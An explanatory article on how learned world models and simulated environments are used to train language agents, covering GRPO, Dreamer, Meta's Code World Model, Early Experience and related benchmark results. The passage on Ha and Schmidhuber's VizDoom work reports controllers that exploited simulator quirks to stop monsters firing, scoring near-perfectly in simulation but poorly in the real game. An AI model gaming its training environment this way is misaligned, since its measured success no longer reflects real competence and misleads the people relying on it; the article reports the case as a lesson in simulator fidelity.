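# Training language models with learned world models and simulated environments

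## What world models are and how they enter language model training

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. World Labs' essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Artificial intelligence researchers long used the idea mainly in robotics and game-playing programs. More recently, laboratories have applied it to language models that work as agents, reading the result of each action before choosing the next.

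An agent's success at repairing programs or booking flights depends on how a terminal or website responds to its actions. Learning to predict those responses might make the agent more competent. A separate predictor might also replace the real terminal during training, or the agent might test a command on the predictor before running it for real. Researchers call all of this world modelling, although the methods and the evidence for them differ.

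### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix `report.py`, a script that should add up a year's sales but now crashes. The agent runs `python report.py`, and the terminal prints an error because the file `sales_2025.csv` does not exist. The agent then runs `ls` and finds two files in the folder, `report.py` and `sales_2026.csv`.

The terminal and the files behind it are the environment, the term for whatever answers the agent's actions. Each command is an action, and the text that comes back is an observation. The task and everything that has happened since, in order, make up the history. The agent's rule for choosing its next command is its policy. For a language model, the policy is the model's own weights, which assign a probability to every command it could write. With the notation slightly simplified from Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*,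 the two central objects are:

policy: p(action | history)

world model: p(next observation | history, action)

The policy gives the probability that the agent's next command is `ls`. Given `ls`, the world model assigns a probability to each possible output. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of that command together with that output, which is why a language model can do both jobs. If a developer writes out the whole interaction as one text, ordinary next-token prediction (a token is a word or part of a word) trains the policy on the tokens in actions and the world model on the tokens in observations, with no change to the architecture. Zhu cautions that a model that produces plausible continuations may still be wrong about the effect of an unfamiliar action, or over a long interaction.

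Prediction is also hard because an observation shows only part of the environment's state, a condition called *partial observability*. A robot's camera, for example, records the front of a closed drawer but not its contents. In the script's folder, the crash comes from a settings file, `.env`, in which someone has left the year at 2025. A plain `ls` does not list files whose names begin with a dot, so the file is part of the state but missing from the observation. A good world model therefore has to assign some probability to every hidden state that fits the history. Before the agent runs `ls -a`, which does list hidden files, the model should predict a range of printouts, some with an `.env` and some without. Partial observability is severe on a real computer. As *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out, the state may be too large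 to write into a single prompt, so the predictor works from a selection that can omit the file that matters.

A rollout is one attempt at the task, from the first command to the last. A verifier then checks whether the agent completed the task. Here the verifier can be a short test program that runs the repaired script and compares the total with the correct figure. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

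### Training from examples and training from rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, developers start from records of good behaviour, such as the commands a skilled programmer used to repair similar scripts. Training raises the probability of each token in the record, given the tokens before it. Wolfe explains in *Agentic World Models* that this is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to a smaller and more selective body of text. A laboratory can also apply it on a large scale between general pretraining and the final tuning, a stage that many now call mid-training. The weakness of imitation is that it rewards matching the record, regardless of whether the agent succeeds. Once the agent makes a mistake that no demonstrator made, it has no examples for the resulting situation, and its errors compound.

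Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the agent on its own attempts, called rollouts. The verifier scores each rollout, and an update makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook of failed and repaired training runs, that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, while RL with a program as judge, such as a unit test, teaches judgment.

The RL method that matters most for language agents is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network. It runs several attempts at the same task and uses their average as the yardstick:

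advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take four rollouts on `report.py`. One finds the `.env` file and passes the test; the other three edit the script in ways that fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.75; divided by four, they give 0.1875, whose square root is 0.433. The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This is the formula as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Some code, including Wolfe's, divides by three instead of four inside the root and arrives at +1.5 and −0.5.)

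GRPO then attaches that single number to every token the agent wrote in the rollout, which is a crude way to assign credit. The sensible opening command, `python report.py`, occurs in all four attempts, so it receives +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, and these contributions cancel if the rollouts are equally long. The remaining update comes from the differences between the attempts, mainly the step where one of them looked for hidden files. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

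If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing, regardless of how much output the terminal printed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent; DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes them through its sampling method. Dividing by the standard deviation also has a side effect. With two successes in four, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a lone success counts for more than a shared one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias linked to question difficulty. It also identifies a second bias, which comes from dividing by answer length and favours shorter correct answers. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

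The standard way to train agents also masks the observations, so the model is updated only on tokens that the agent wrote. The error message and the file listing influence the agent's next command, but the model is not trained to predict them.

### Learned simulators before language models

Agents learned from predictive models long before language model agents existed. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of designs that alternate between the real world and a learned model of it. On a navigation task, one Dyna agent learned by trial and error, built a model of what its moves did, and planned routes with the model while still improving it. Sutton allowed for errors in the model, and the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) refers to planning with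 "ofttimes incorrect world models".

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) replaced the training environment with a learned model. They tested this on a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving it. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play, then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely in the simulated game these networks produced, then moved it to the real game.

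The early controllers cheated. They found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing, or that made a half-formed fireball vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by raising the simulator's "temperature", a setting that makes its predictions more random, and measured what happened:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
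| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with an almost perfect score in the simulator did worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and explains that "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network." The best results in the real game came from training in a simulator whose fireballs moved more erratically than the real ones. Fidelity, which is how closely a simulator's observations match those of the real environment, is therefore distinct from sim-to-real transfer, which is how far skill gained in the simulator carries over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly defines model error by its effect on planning rather than by statistical fit.

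The Dreamer agents merged Ha and Schmidhuber's two predictive networks into one and scaled up the approach. Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples, though it needed up to 100 million steps in the actual game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without interacting with the game. They first trained a video-predicting model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then taught it to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally ran RL on imagined rollouts alone.

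Over 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. No agent had previously found a diamond without access to the game during training. The pickaxe result is stronger evidence, since a policy built on Gemma 3, Google's general vision-language model, and trained to imitate the same recordings made one in only 11% of episodes. Among policies trained only by imitation, those that started from the video-predicting model beat those that started from Gemma 3, which suggests that learning to predict had taught the model something useful for acting before any practice in the simulator.

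### Three uses of a world model

Language-agent researchers have adopted world models in several ways. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) lists work that trains models on observed transitions, generates data with simulators, or plans with imagined steps. These approaches differ clearly in the failing script example.

Prediction can be a training task for the agent itself. In next-state prediction, the training example contains the history up to `python report.py`, and the target is the error text that the terminal printed. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reproduces such a prompt for ScienceWorld, a text environment. The model is assigned the role of world model, receives the task, the history, the current observation and the action, and must reason step by step before predicting the next observation. The same weights later serve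 as the policy, which issues commands as usual and does not have to predict their results. The hope is that a model that has learned which settings produce which errors will look in the settings file sooner. Developers can add the task in mid-training, in supervised fine-tuning or during RL, where it makes use of observations that would otherwise be masked. Robotics offers some evidence that the agent can skip the forecast when it acts. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, a model trained jointly on actions and future video frames, which stays competitive when it does not generate the frames at run time.

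A world model can instead supply the environment, with a language model simulating the terminal in text. When the agent writes `python report.py`, the simulator writes an error message. When the agent writes `ls`, the simulator makes up a directory listing. GRPO updates the agent after a group of such rollouts, but the agent must eventually work on a real machine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, includes a case similar to the running example, in which an agent runs a Python script and the simulator has to reason about memory and array sizes to predict that the script will run out of memory.

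The arrangement spares developers the work of setting up and resetting real machines, but it brings problems that a real terminal does not have. If the simulator invents an `.env` file at step four, the file must still be there at step nine. The verifier also loses its footing, since there is no repaired script on any disk to test, and the reward has to come from a learned predictor or from a model that judges the transcript. (Simulated environments need not be learned at all. A program can imitate a website, and a game is a simulated world from the start.)

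The remaining use is planning, in which the agent consults a world model before it acts, without any change to the agent's weights. For the script, the agent might draft three commands: change the file name inside `report.py`, rename the sales file, or run `ls -a`. The world model predicts the result of each, a scorer rates the predictions, and the agent runs only the highest-rated command in the real terminal. WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues built for web agents, works this way. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested a version in which the policy proposes three actions and the world model runs three independent simulations of each, some of them several steps deep. A value function scores every simulation ten times, for 90 scores in total, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent then executes the action with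 the highest mean score.

Success in one of these roles is weak evidence about the others. An agent can improve by learning to predict the next state and still simulate a terminal poorly over fifty steps. A simulator that is good enough to practise in may be too slow or too inaccurate to consult before every click. Qwen-AgentWorld distinguishes "decoupled" from "unified" designs, and Wolfe similarly distinguishes standalone world models from agents that contain one. Both distinctions depend on whether the world model is separate from the agent, which doesn't determine its role, since an agent can either practise in a standalone model or consult it before acting.

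### Video, 3D and text

Outside language model research, "world model" usually suggests video. The survey *World Models* (2026), which shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, finds no accepted definition of the term. It proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions to support decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and may offer no control. World Labs instead classifies world models by their output. A renderer produces pixels for people to view, a simulator produces the state itself, with geometry and physics that hold up under inspection, and a planner produces actions. Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene in real time as a user moves through it, is a renderer under this scheme. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Dreamer 4 directly with Genie 3, because Genie 3 accepts only camera movements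 and one generic "interact" button, which are too few controls for Minecraft.

Text world models fit the scheme awkwardly. A language model that imitates a terminal outputs observations, so it is closer to a renderer than to what World Labs calls a simulator, even though "text simulator" is its natural name. Text output also differs from video in practical ways. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, stresses that people and programs can read, edit and verify the predicted text, and that it can be fed directly back into a language agent. Errors in video models tend to show up as drift. Dreamer 4, for example, keeps a scene consistent over a context of 9.6 seconds, and items in its inventory screens sometimes change. In text, one wrong character in a file name can send the agent after a file that does not exist.

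Text world models can also simulate screens to a limited extent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* represents phone, browser and desktop displays as structured lists of interface elements rather than pixels. When an agent taps "Buy Now" on a product page, the model writes the code for the checkout page that should follow, and ordinary software renders it.

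## Meta's Code World Model, trained on what programs do when they run

Code suits world modelling because a computer can run the program to get the right answer to every prediction. Running a short program takes almost no compute, and the interpreter, the software that executes Python code, can report the value of every local variable after each line. Much less of the state is therefore hidden than when an agent types commands into a terminal. Ordinary training makes little use of this information. A model trained on the source of `report.py` learns which tokens tend to follow which, but the file does not contain the values that its variables take when it runs.

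Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, set out to add those values to the training data. Its Code World Model (CWM) has 32 billion parameters, and Meta released the weights for noncommercial research. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes CWM as the first language model with public weights to be trained on a large scale on records of Python execution during mid-training.

### Traces and agent recordings

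An execution trace records a program's run line by line. The FAIR team collected Python functions from online sources and ran them on generated inputs, producing traces of more than 120 million functions. It added 70,000 traces of solutions to programming contests, along with traces of test suites from real software repositories. It also had a Qwen model describe many of the traces in plain English. For standalone functions, it kept the descriptions that ended in the correct output, about 75 million in all. Prose can skip the uninteresting steps in a loop, and it is closer to the text in which a model later reasons.

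The other kind of data comes from ForagerAgent, an agent that uses an existing Llama or Qwen model to edit files and run commands inside containers, which are isolated copies of a repository with everything needed to run it. In 55% of its tasks, the agent tries to fix a real issue from GitHub. For the rest, the team first breaks a working function, for instance by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement, and checks that the tests now fail. The team collected 3 million rollouts from 3,150 repositories and kept the failed attempts, since a bad repair still shows how the environment responds. CWM learned to predict both the agent's commands and the environment's replies, but the team masked half of the replies at random because the replies were too similar.

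Preparing programs to run can take a lot of work, even when running them is easy. Old repositories depend on particular versions of other software, and the team had to automate installation to obtain about 35,000 working containers. Some programs also behave differently from one run to the next. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which extends trace data to 14 programming languages, ran each file three times and discarded about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or inconsistent.

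CWM first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion in mid-training. World-model data made up 30% of this second stage, or roughly 1.5 trillion tokens. Another 40% was general code, and the remaining 30% repeated the earlier mixture to prevent forgetting. The model then went through supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, followed by RL on software repair, contest problems and mathematics, using a version of GRPO that makes the same two corrections as Dr. GRPO. The team masked the observations during RL, whereas Microsoft's later ECHO method trains on them.

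### A three-line program in the trace format

Take this function, called with the list `[2, 3]`:

```
def total(sales):
    sales.append(5)
    return sum(sales)
```

The model sees the source code, with a comment marking where the trace begins, and the first frame of the trace. A frame normally pairs an observation, the local variables just before a line runs, with an action, the line itself. The model must write the remaining frames:

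| Frame | Event | Local variables, or value returned | Line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (given) | call | `{"sales": "[2, 3]"}` | `def total(sales):` |
| 2 (predicted) | next line | `{"sales": ".."}` | `sales.append(5)` |
| 3 (predicted) | next line | `{"sales": "[2, 3, 5]"}` | `return sum(sales)` |
| 4 (predicted) | return | `"10"` | `return sum(sales)` |

The two dots mean that a variable has not changed. To write frame 3 correctly, the model has to predict that `append` changes the list in place, although the line contains no equals sign. The model also predicts which line runs next. That is trivial here, but in a program with loops and conditions it requires predicting which branch the computer will take. The format omits global variables and outside effects, so if a program writes to a file, the trace doesn't record the file's new contents.

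A user can also ask CWM to predict a function's returned value directly from the call, without writing the trace. The FAIR team compared the two modes on CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. CWM gave the correct output for 58.1% of them when it predicted the value directly and for 87.7% when it wrote the full trace. It reached 94.3% when it reasoned freely in English, but used an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace.

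In its traces, CWM predicted about 97% of states and about 97% of lines exactly, but a single error can still make the result wrong. In a function that processes the string "hosu", CWM computed a starting position as 1 instead of 0, carried the error through an otherwise orderly trace and returned "osu". Reasoning in English avoided that mistake by breaking the calculation into parts. In another example, where a loop inserts items into the list it is reading, the trace was right and the English reasoning was wrong.

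These accuracies apply to easy material. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) notes that CruxEval covers short generated functions, and that other evaluations have found models fragile on repeated steps. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) gave the released CWM the harder task of predicting the output of its own solutions to contest problems. It was right 57.7% of the time on one set of problems and 68.6% on another.

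### Scores on software and coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues, and an agent solves one when its changes to the repository pass hidden tests. The FAIR team reported that CWM scored 53.9% with a single attempt per issue and 65.8% with extra attempts. For the higher score, CWM wrote 16 candidate repairs and 40 new tests for each issue. The team filtered the tests, ran the most promising candidates against the remaining tests, and submitted the candidate that passed the most. Choosing by a simple vote among the candidates scored 58.4%. The tests ran on a real machine, so the 12-point gap between the single-attempt score and 65.8% is not evidence that CWM's predictions of execution were useful.

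The single-attempt score also depended on the software that connects the model to the repository. It fell to 42.1% when the team removed the dedicated editing tools and left only a command line, and to between 36% and 43% in two agent frameworks built outside Meta.

On recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, CWM scored 68.6%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-32B, an open model of the same size. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, CWM scored 76.0%, below Qwen3-32B's 81.4%. It scored 26.3% on Terminal-Bench, where an agent completes varied jobs at a command line. These were good results for a model of its size in 2025, but newer models have since passed them.

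### How much the world-model data contributed

CWM was trained on a great deal of ordinary code and had a long RL run in addition to its training on traces, so a high score doesn't show that the traces were responsible. To separate the effects of different training data, the FAIR team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. These models were all trained on the same first 6 trillion tokens, followed by 1 trillion tokens of mid-training on data that differed between models. The pull requests in the table are proposed changes to GitHub repositories.

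| Data in mid-training | CruxEval, output prediction | SWE-bench Verified, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three special datasets | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and ForagerAgent | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The traces raised output prediction by 29 points but did not change performance on software repair. The ForagerAgent data, which consists of agent recordings, added 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 18 of its 500 issues, and pull requests added 4 points. The 3.7 points are the only measured gain in an agent's performance from world-model data, and they were measured in a model a quarter of CWM's size.

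Even those 3.7 points are hard to interpret. The 8B model trained on both the environment's replies and a capable agent's commands in the ForagerAgent rollouts, so it may have improved by imitating the commands rather than by learning to predict the replies. A run with all the replies masked would have separated these effects, but the team reports none. It also didn't test traces without pull requests, or ForagerAgent data without traces.

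The larger gap is that no experiment tested whether the world-model data helps with RL. The team argues that an agent which already knows how its environment behaves can spend RL learning which actions succeed. But the 8B comparison stopped before RL, and no 32B model went through the full process without the data, so we don't know how much of the 53.9% depends on it. Later stages certainly mattered a great deal. Before the final RL run, the team repeatedly trained a version of the model with RL, selected its best rollouts and used them for fine-tuning. Over these rounds, the fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 43%. Without such rollouts, it solved almost nothing because it kept making formatting errors.

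Another comparison suggests that general reasoning can replace some of what traces teach. The team built 230 small programs, half of which never finish on some inputs, and asked models to identify them. With reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored about 94%. Without it, CWM scored 37% and Qwen 49%, both below the 50% a model would get by answering that every program finishes.

### Whether predicting execution helps a model write code

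Several later experiments repeat the split in the CWM ablation. A model can apparently get much better at working out what a given program does without getting any better at writing one. In one experiment, Maimon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CWM, fine-tuned two small Qwen models on about 80 million traces retold in English. The control models had the same training budget but different data. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 48.5% to 75.5% on CruxEval's output prediction. Its code-writing scores barely changed, going from 41.4% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 63.4% to 63.2% on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

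Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar result for program repair in *Do Code Semantics Help?*. They fine-tuned three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of faulty and corrected programs, either without traces or with traces in one of five formats. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-Coder repaired 39.2% of the faulty programs after training without traces, and between 37.0% and 40.5% after training with them. The training traces were in the input, next to the faulty code, so this tests learning to use traces more than learning to predict them.

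The best evidence on the other side comes from Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, who used RL to teach prediction. Fine-tuning never checks whether the steps of an explanation are right, so they turned each trace into questions with a single correct answer, such as which statement runs next or what value a variable now has. The reward combines these answers with the final output:

reward = 2 × [(1 − α) × output correct + α × share of step questions correct]

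They set α to 0.5. If a model predicts the output of `total` correctly and answers seven of ten step questions correctly, its reward is 2 × (0.5 + 0.35) = 1.7. If it gets the output wrong and the same seven questions right, its reward is 0.7. Under GRPO, this partial credit can still provide a training signal when every attempt in a group gets the output wrong.

After this stage, Tang and colleagues trained the model to write programs, with unit tests as the reward. Average scores over nine measures of code writing came out as follows for a 7-billion-parameter model:

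| Training before the unit-test stage | Average score in code writing |
|---|---|
| None | 53.9 |
| RL on predicting inputs and outputs | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on predicting inputs and outputs | 54.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL that also rewards the intermediate steps | 57.1 |

The last model scored 3.2 points higher than the one trained on unit tests without a preliminary stage, though some of that gain may come from the additional training. The bottom two rows, which differ in the reward, give a fairer comparison and show a gain of 2.2 points. Learning to predict execution therefore helped the model write code, but the gain was small compared with the 20 points by which the same preliminary training improved its predictions.

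Prediction can also help after the code is written. Maimon and colleagues trained CWM further with RL, both to solve contest problems and to predict what programs print. The model then drafted a solution, predicted its output on the sample tests in the problem statement, and either submitted the draft or revised it. It solved 63.2% of one set of problems this way, compared with 60.8% for a CWM trained only to solve problems and 65.3% when real execution replaced the predictions. Its first drafts alone solved only 57.8%, so the improvement came from checking the drafts, not from writing better ones. Checking also used more computation than the single attempt allowed to the model trained only to solve problems. The procedure depends on the extra RL, without which it lowered the released CWM's score by 4.8 points. Choosing among several independent drafts by their predicted outputs also raised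 the share of correct solutions, by up to 5.5 points.

Even a perfect predictor of execution would be limited in how much it could help a model repair code. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) gave a model real traces of its own failing programs, the most a world model could provide. The model became less likely to submit the same code again, but its accuracy on 175 LiveCodeBench problems barely changed, at 51.7% without traces, 52.1% with one and 50.9% with all of them. Many of the programs ran exactly as the model had intended but were based on the wrong idea, which a record of their variables does not reveal.

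Predicting a program's execution would be most useful where running it is slow or impossible. Maimon and colleagues give the example of MLE-bench, a machine-learning engineering benchmark on which one run can take nine hours. But their results come from single-file contest programs, which are easy to run, and running them gave better scores than predicting their output.

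## Early Experience, in which agents learn from the consequences of their own actions without rewards

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), all the agents imitate the same demonstrations, and some also learn to predict what the environment does. This comparison helps separate the benefit of prediction from that of imitation, which the CWM team did not do. Researchers at Meta and Ohio State University first released the work in October 2025.

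Early Experience is meant for environments that give no usable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. In such environments, developers usually train agents to imitate experts. Early Experience also trains them on actions the experts did not take and the results of those actions.

### Trying what the expert did not do

At each step of an expert demonstration, developers put the environment in the state the expert faced, try K other actions and record the observation that follows each one. Nobody scores these actions. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, one task is to put two books on a bed. At a desk, the expert picks up a book. The alternatives include examining a drawer, which returns "Nothing happens", and checking the inventory, which is empty. With eight alternatives at each step, plus the expert's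 own action, 21,031 demonstrated steps become 189,279 training examples.

Training has two stages. The model first learns to predict each recorded observation by minimising this loss, summed over all the examples:

loss = − Σ log p(next observation | current state, action)

If the model gives "Nothing happens" a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The second stage trains the same weights to imitate the expert's actions. Zhang and colleagues call the method *implicit world modeling* because the agent does not have to write out a prediction when it acts. When observations are long, as with web pages, the model predicts a short summary instead of the full text.

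The paper's other method, self-reflection, uses the recorded outcomes to teach the agent to weigh actions against the goal, rather than to predict what they do. The model reads the expert's action, the alternatives, and the result of each, then writes a monologue explaining why the expert's choice was better. In training, the model sees only the current state and must produce the monologue followed by the expert's action. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model might write that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit, so a $15 blue one is the better choice.

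### Gains over imitation

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, in eight environments. They chose the number of training steps that suited imitation and held prediction to the same total, so it received no extra updates. The 8B model's success rates were as follows (for SearchQA, the figure is a score for overlap with the correct answer):

| Environment | Imitation | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
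|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing several searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

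Both methods beat imitation for every model in every environment, but the gains varied widely. The largest gain from prediction was on WebShop, where the 3B model went from 41.8% to 60.2%, but the 7B model gained only 4.6 points there. On ALFWorld, all three models gained about 5 points. On WebArena-Lite, the 8B model went from solving 8 of the 165 tasks to solving 14. A 72B Qwen model rose from 12.7% to 17.6% on the same tasks, which only equals the paper's score for GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model that received no extra training.

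Prediction also helped on tasks unlike the demonstrations. On ALFWorld's out-of-domain tasks, the 8B model improved from 63.3% to 78.1%, a gain nearly three times as large as on familiar tasks. The tool-use benchmark has harder variants in which a function or an argument is missing, or irrelevant data fills the context. On these variants, the 7B model improved from 7.6% to 12.9%, but the 8B model only from 6.7% to 7.6%.

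The method can also work with many fewer human demonstrations. On WebShop, the 8B model did better with one eighth of the demonstrations (about 200 of 1,571) than imitation did with all of them. On ALFWorld, it needed half to do better. Trying more alternative actions at each step kept improving prediction, but self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives, partly because a larger set sometimes includes another action that would also succeed.

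Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agent benefits merely from seeing which actions the expert rejected. They trained the 8B model to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives without showing it any outcomes. Its best WebShop score was 53.1%, between the scores for imitation and prediction, before training collapsed within tens of steps. In another comparison, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on those reasons cut its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. The recorded outcomes seem to matter, although the unstable training makes the first comparison less convincing.

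Unlike the CWM team, Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect on later RL, running GRPO with identical settings from each trained model in three environments. On WebShop, the 3B model reached 82.0% after imitation and RL, and 92.2% when prediction training came first. The advantage from prediction shrank from 18.4 points before RL to 10.2 after. RL without prior fine-tuning reached only 3.9%. On ALFWorld, the 8B model finished at 97.7% with prediction and 93.8% without.

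### What trip planning needs besides prediction

In TravelPlanner, an agent must plan a trip of several days that meets a budget and other conditions. For the prediction stage, the team tried every valid action at every step of the only 45 demonstrations available and collected more than 70,000 transitions. The 7B model's share of acceptable itineraries rose from 16.7% to 22.2%. With self-reflection, which used far fewer examples, the share was 31.7%.

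A typical prediction target states that a flight costs $474 and leaves $1,226 of a $1,700 budget. This helps the agent track its spending but doesn't tell it whether the remaining money will cover the hotels. The detailed scores reflect this limitation. Prediction lowered the share of itineraries that met all the traveller's explicit demands, such as room type or cuisine, by 3 to 5 points in two of the three models, whereas self-reflection raised it in all three.

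Planning requires an agent to compare the consequences of several actions, and only self-reflection trains it to do so. Learning one-step consequences apparently does not teach that skill by itself. But self-reflection also made the agent reason at length before acting, with a limit of 8,000 tokens on TravelPlanner. On that benchmark, Zhang and colleagues did not test equally long reasoning without the recorded outcomes, so some of self-reflection's lead may come from the reasoning itself.

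### SPA and the value of the prediction step

An agent can also learn to predict the results of its actions from its own play, without an expert. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, SPA, in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* and test it mainly on small puzzles: Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, in which the player crosses slippery ice with holes in it; and a four-by-four Sudoku. Ordinary RL narrowed the agents' behaviour in these games. For a 1.5B model on Sokoban, RL raised the success rate of a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%.

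In SPA, the agent describes the board, writes a plan, predicts the board after its moves and then acts. Before any RL, the developers replace the agent's descriptions and predictions with the true boards from the game's software and fine-tune the agent on the corrected text. After RL, the 1.5B model reached 59.8% on Sokoban. SPA also gives the agent the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets, which account for most of that gain, since RL with coordinates alone reached 52.7%. On FrozenLake, RL with coordinates alone reached 27.6% and the full method reached 70.9%, so most of the gain there came from fine-tuning on the corrected text.

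Chen and colleagues then left out the coordinates and varied what the agent wrote before acting on Sokoban:

| Text before the action | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Plan and prediction | 36.3% |
| Prediction only | 28.9% |
| Plan only | 25.6% |

The agent thus did much worse when it planned without predicting, but the 10.7-point drop does not isolate the effect of prediction, because the bottom row is the ordinary RL run, which also lacked the fine-tuning stage. Another experiment helps separate the two effects. It kept the fine-tuning but excluded the board descriptions and predictions from the loss, and later RL did not benefit. The accuracy of the board descriptions also mattered. In the full method, fine-tuning on the agent's own uncorrected boards gave 39.2% instead of 59.8%.

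Before RL, the prediction stage cut the 1.5B model's success rate on Sokoban from 15.7% to 8.3%. The prediction training helped only once the agent also learned from rewards. An agent trained on Sokoban scored 15.9% on FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%, so the skill did not carry over to that game. All these figures come from single runs.

According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, methods of this kind finish prediction training before starting RL because the two objectives might interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues found some support for this concern. Their adaptation of an earlier method that rewards predictions during RL reached 44.5% on Sokoban, though they caution that it may understate the original method's performance. Microsoft's ECHO nevertheless combines the two objectives.

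### Rewarding the meaning of a prediction

Fine-tuning on exact observations penalises a model for details it cannot know. Before an ALFWorld agent walks to a countertop, it can reasonably expect cutlery there, but not "butterknife 2". *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method, RWML, that rewards predictions for their meaning instead. The model reasons about an action and predicts the next observation. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, then compares the prediction with the real observation:

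distance = 1 − cosine similarity(predicted observation, real observation)

reward = 1 if distance < 0.2, otherwise 0

A prediction with a similarity of 0.85 (a distance of 0.15) earns the reward, while one with a similarity of 0.7 does not. GRPO then makes the rewarded predictions more likely. The agent collects the data in its own rollouts, so RWML needs no demonstrations or task verifier. A missing field in a tool's reply may barely change the embedding, so for those replies the reward is based on word overlap instead.

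The RWML team tested a 7B model on ALFWorld and an 8B model on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and averaged three runs:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on exact observations | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Fine-tuning on exact observations, then RL | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then RL | 87.9% | 43.7% |
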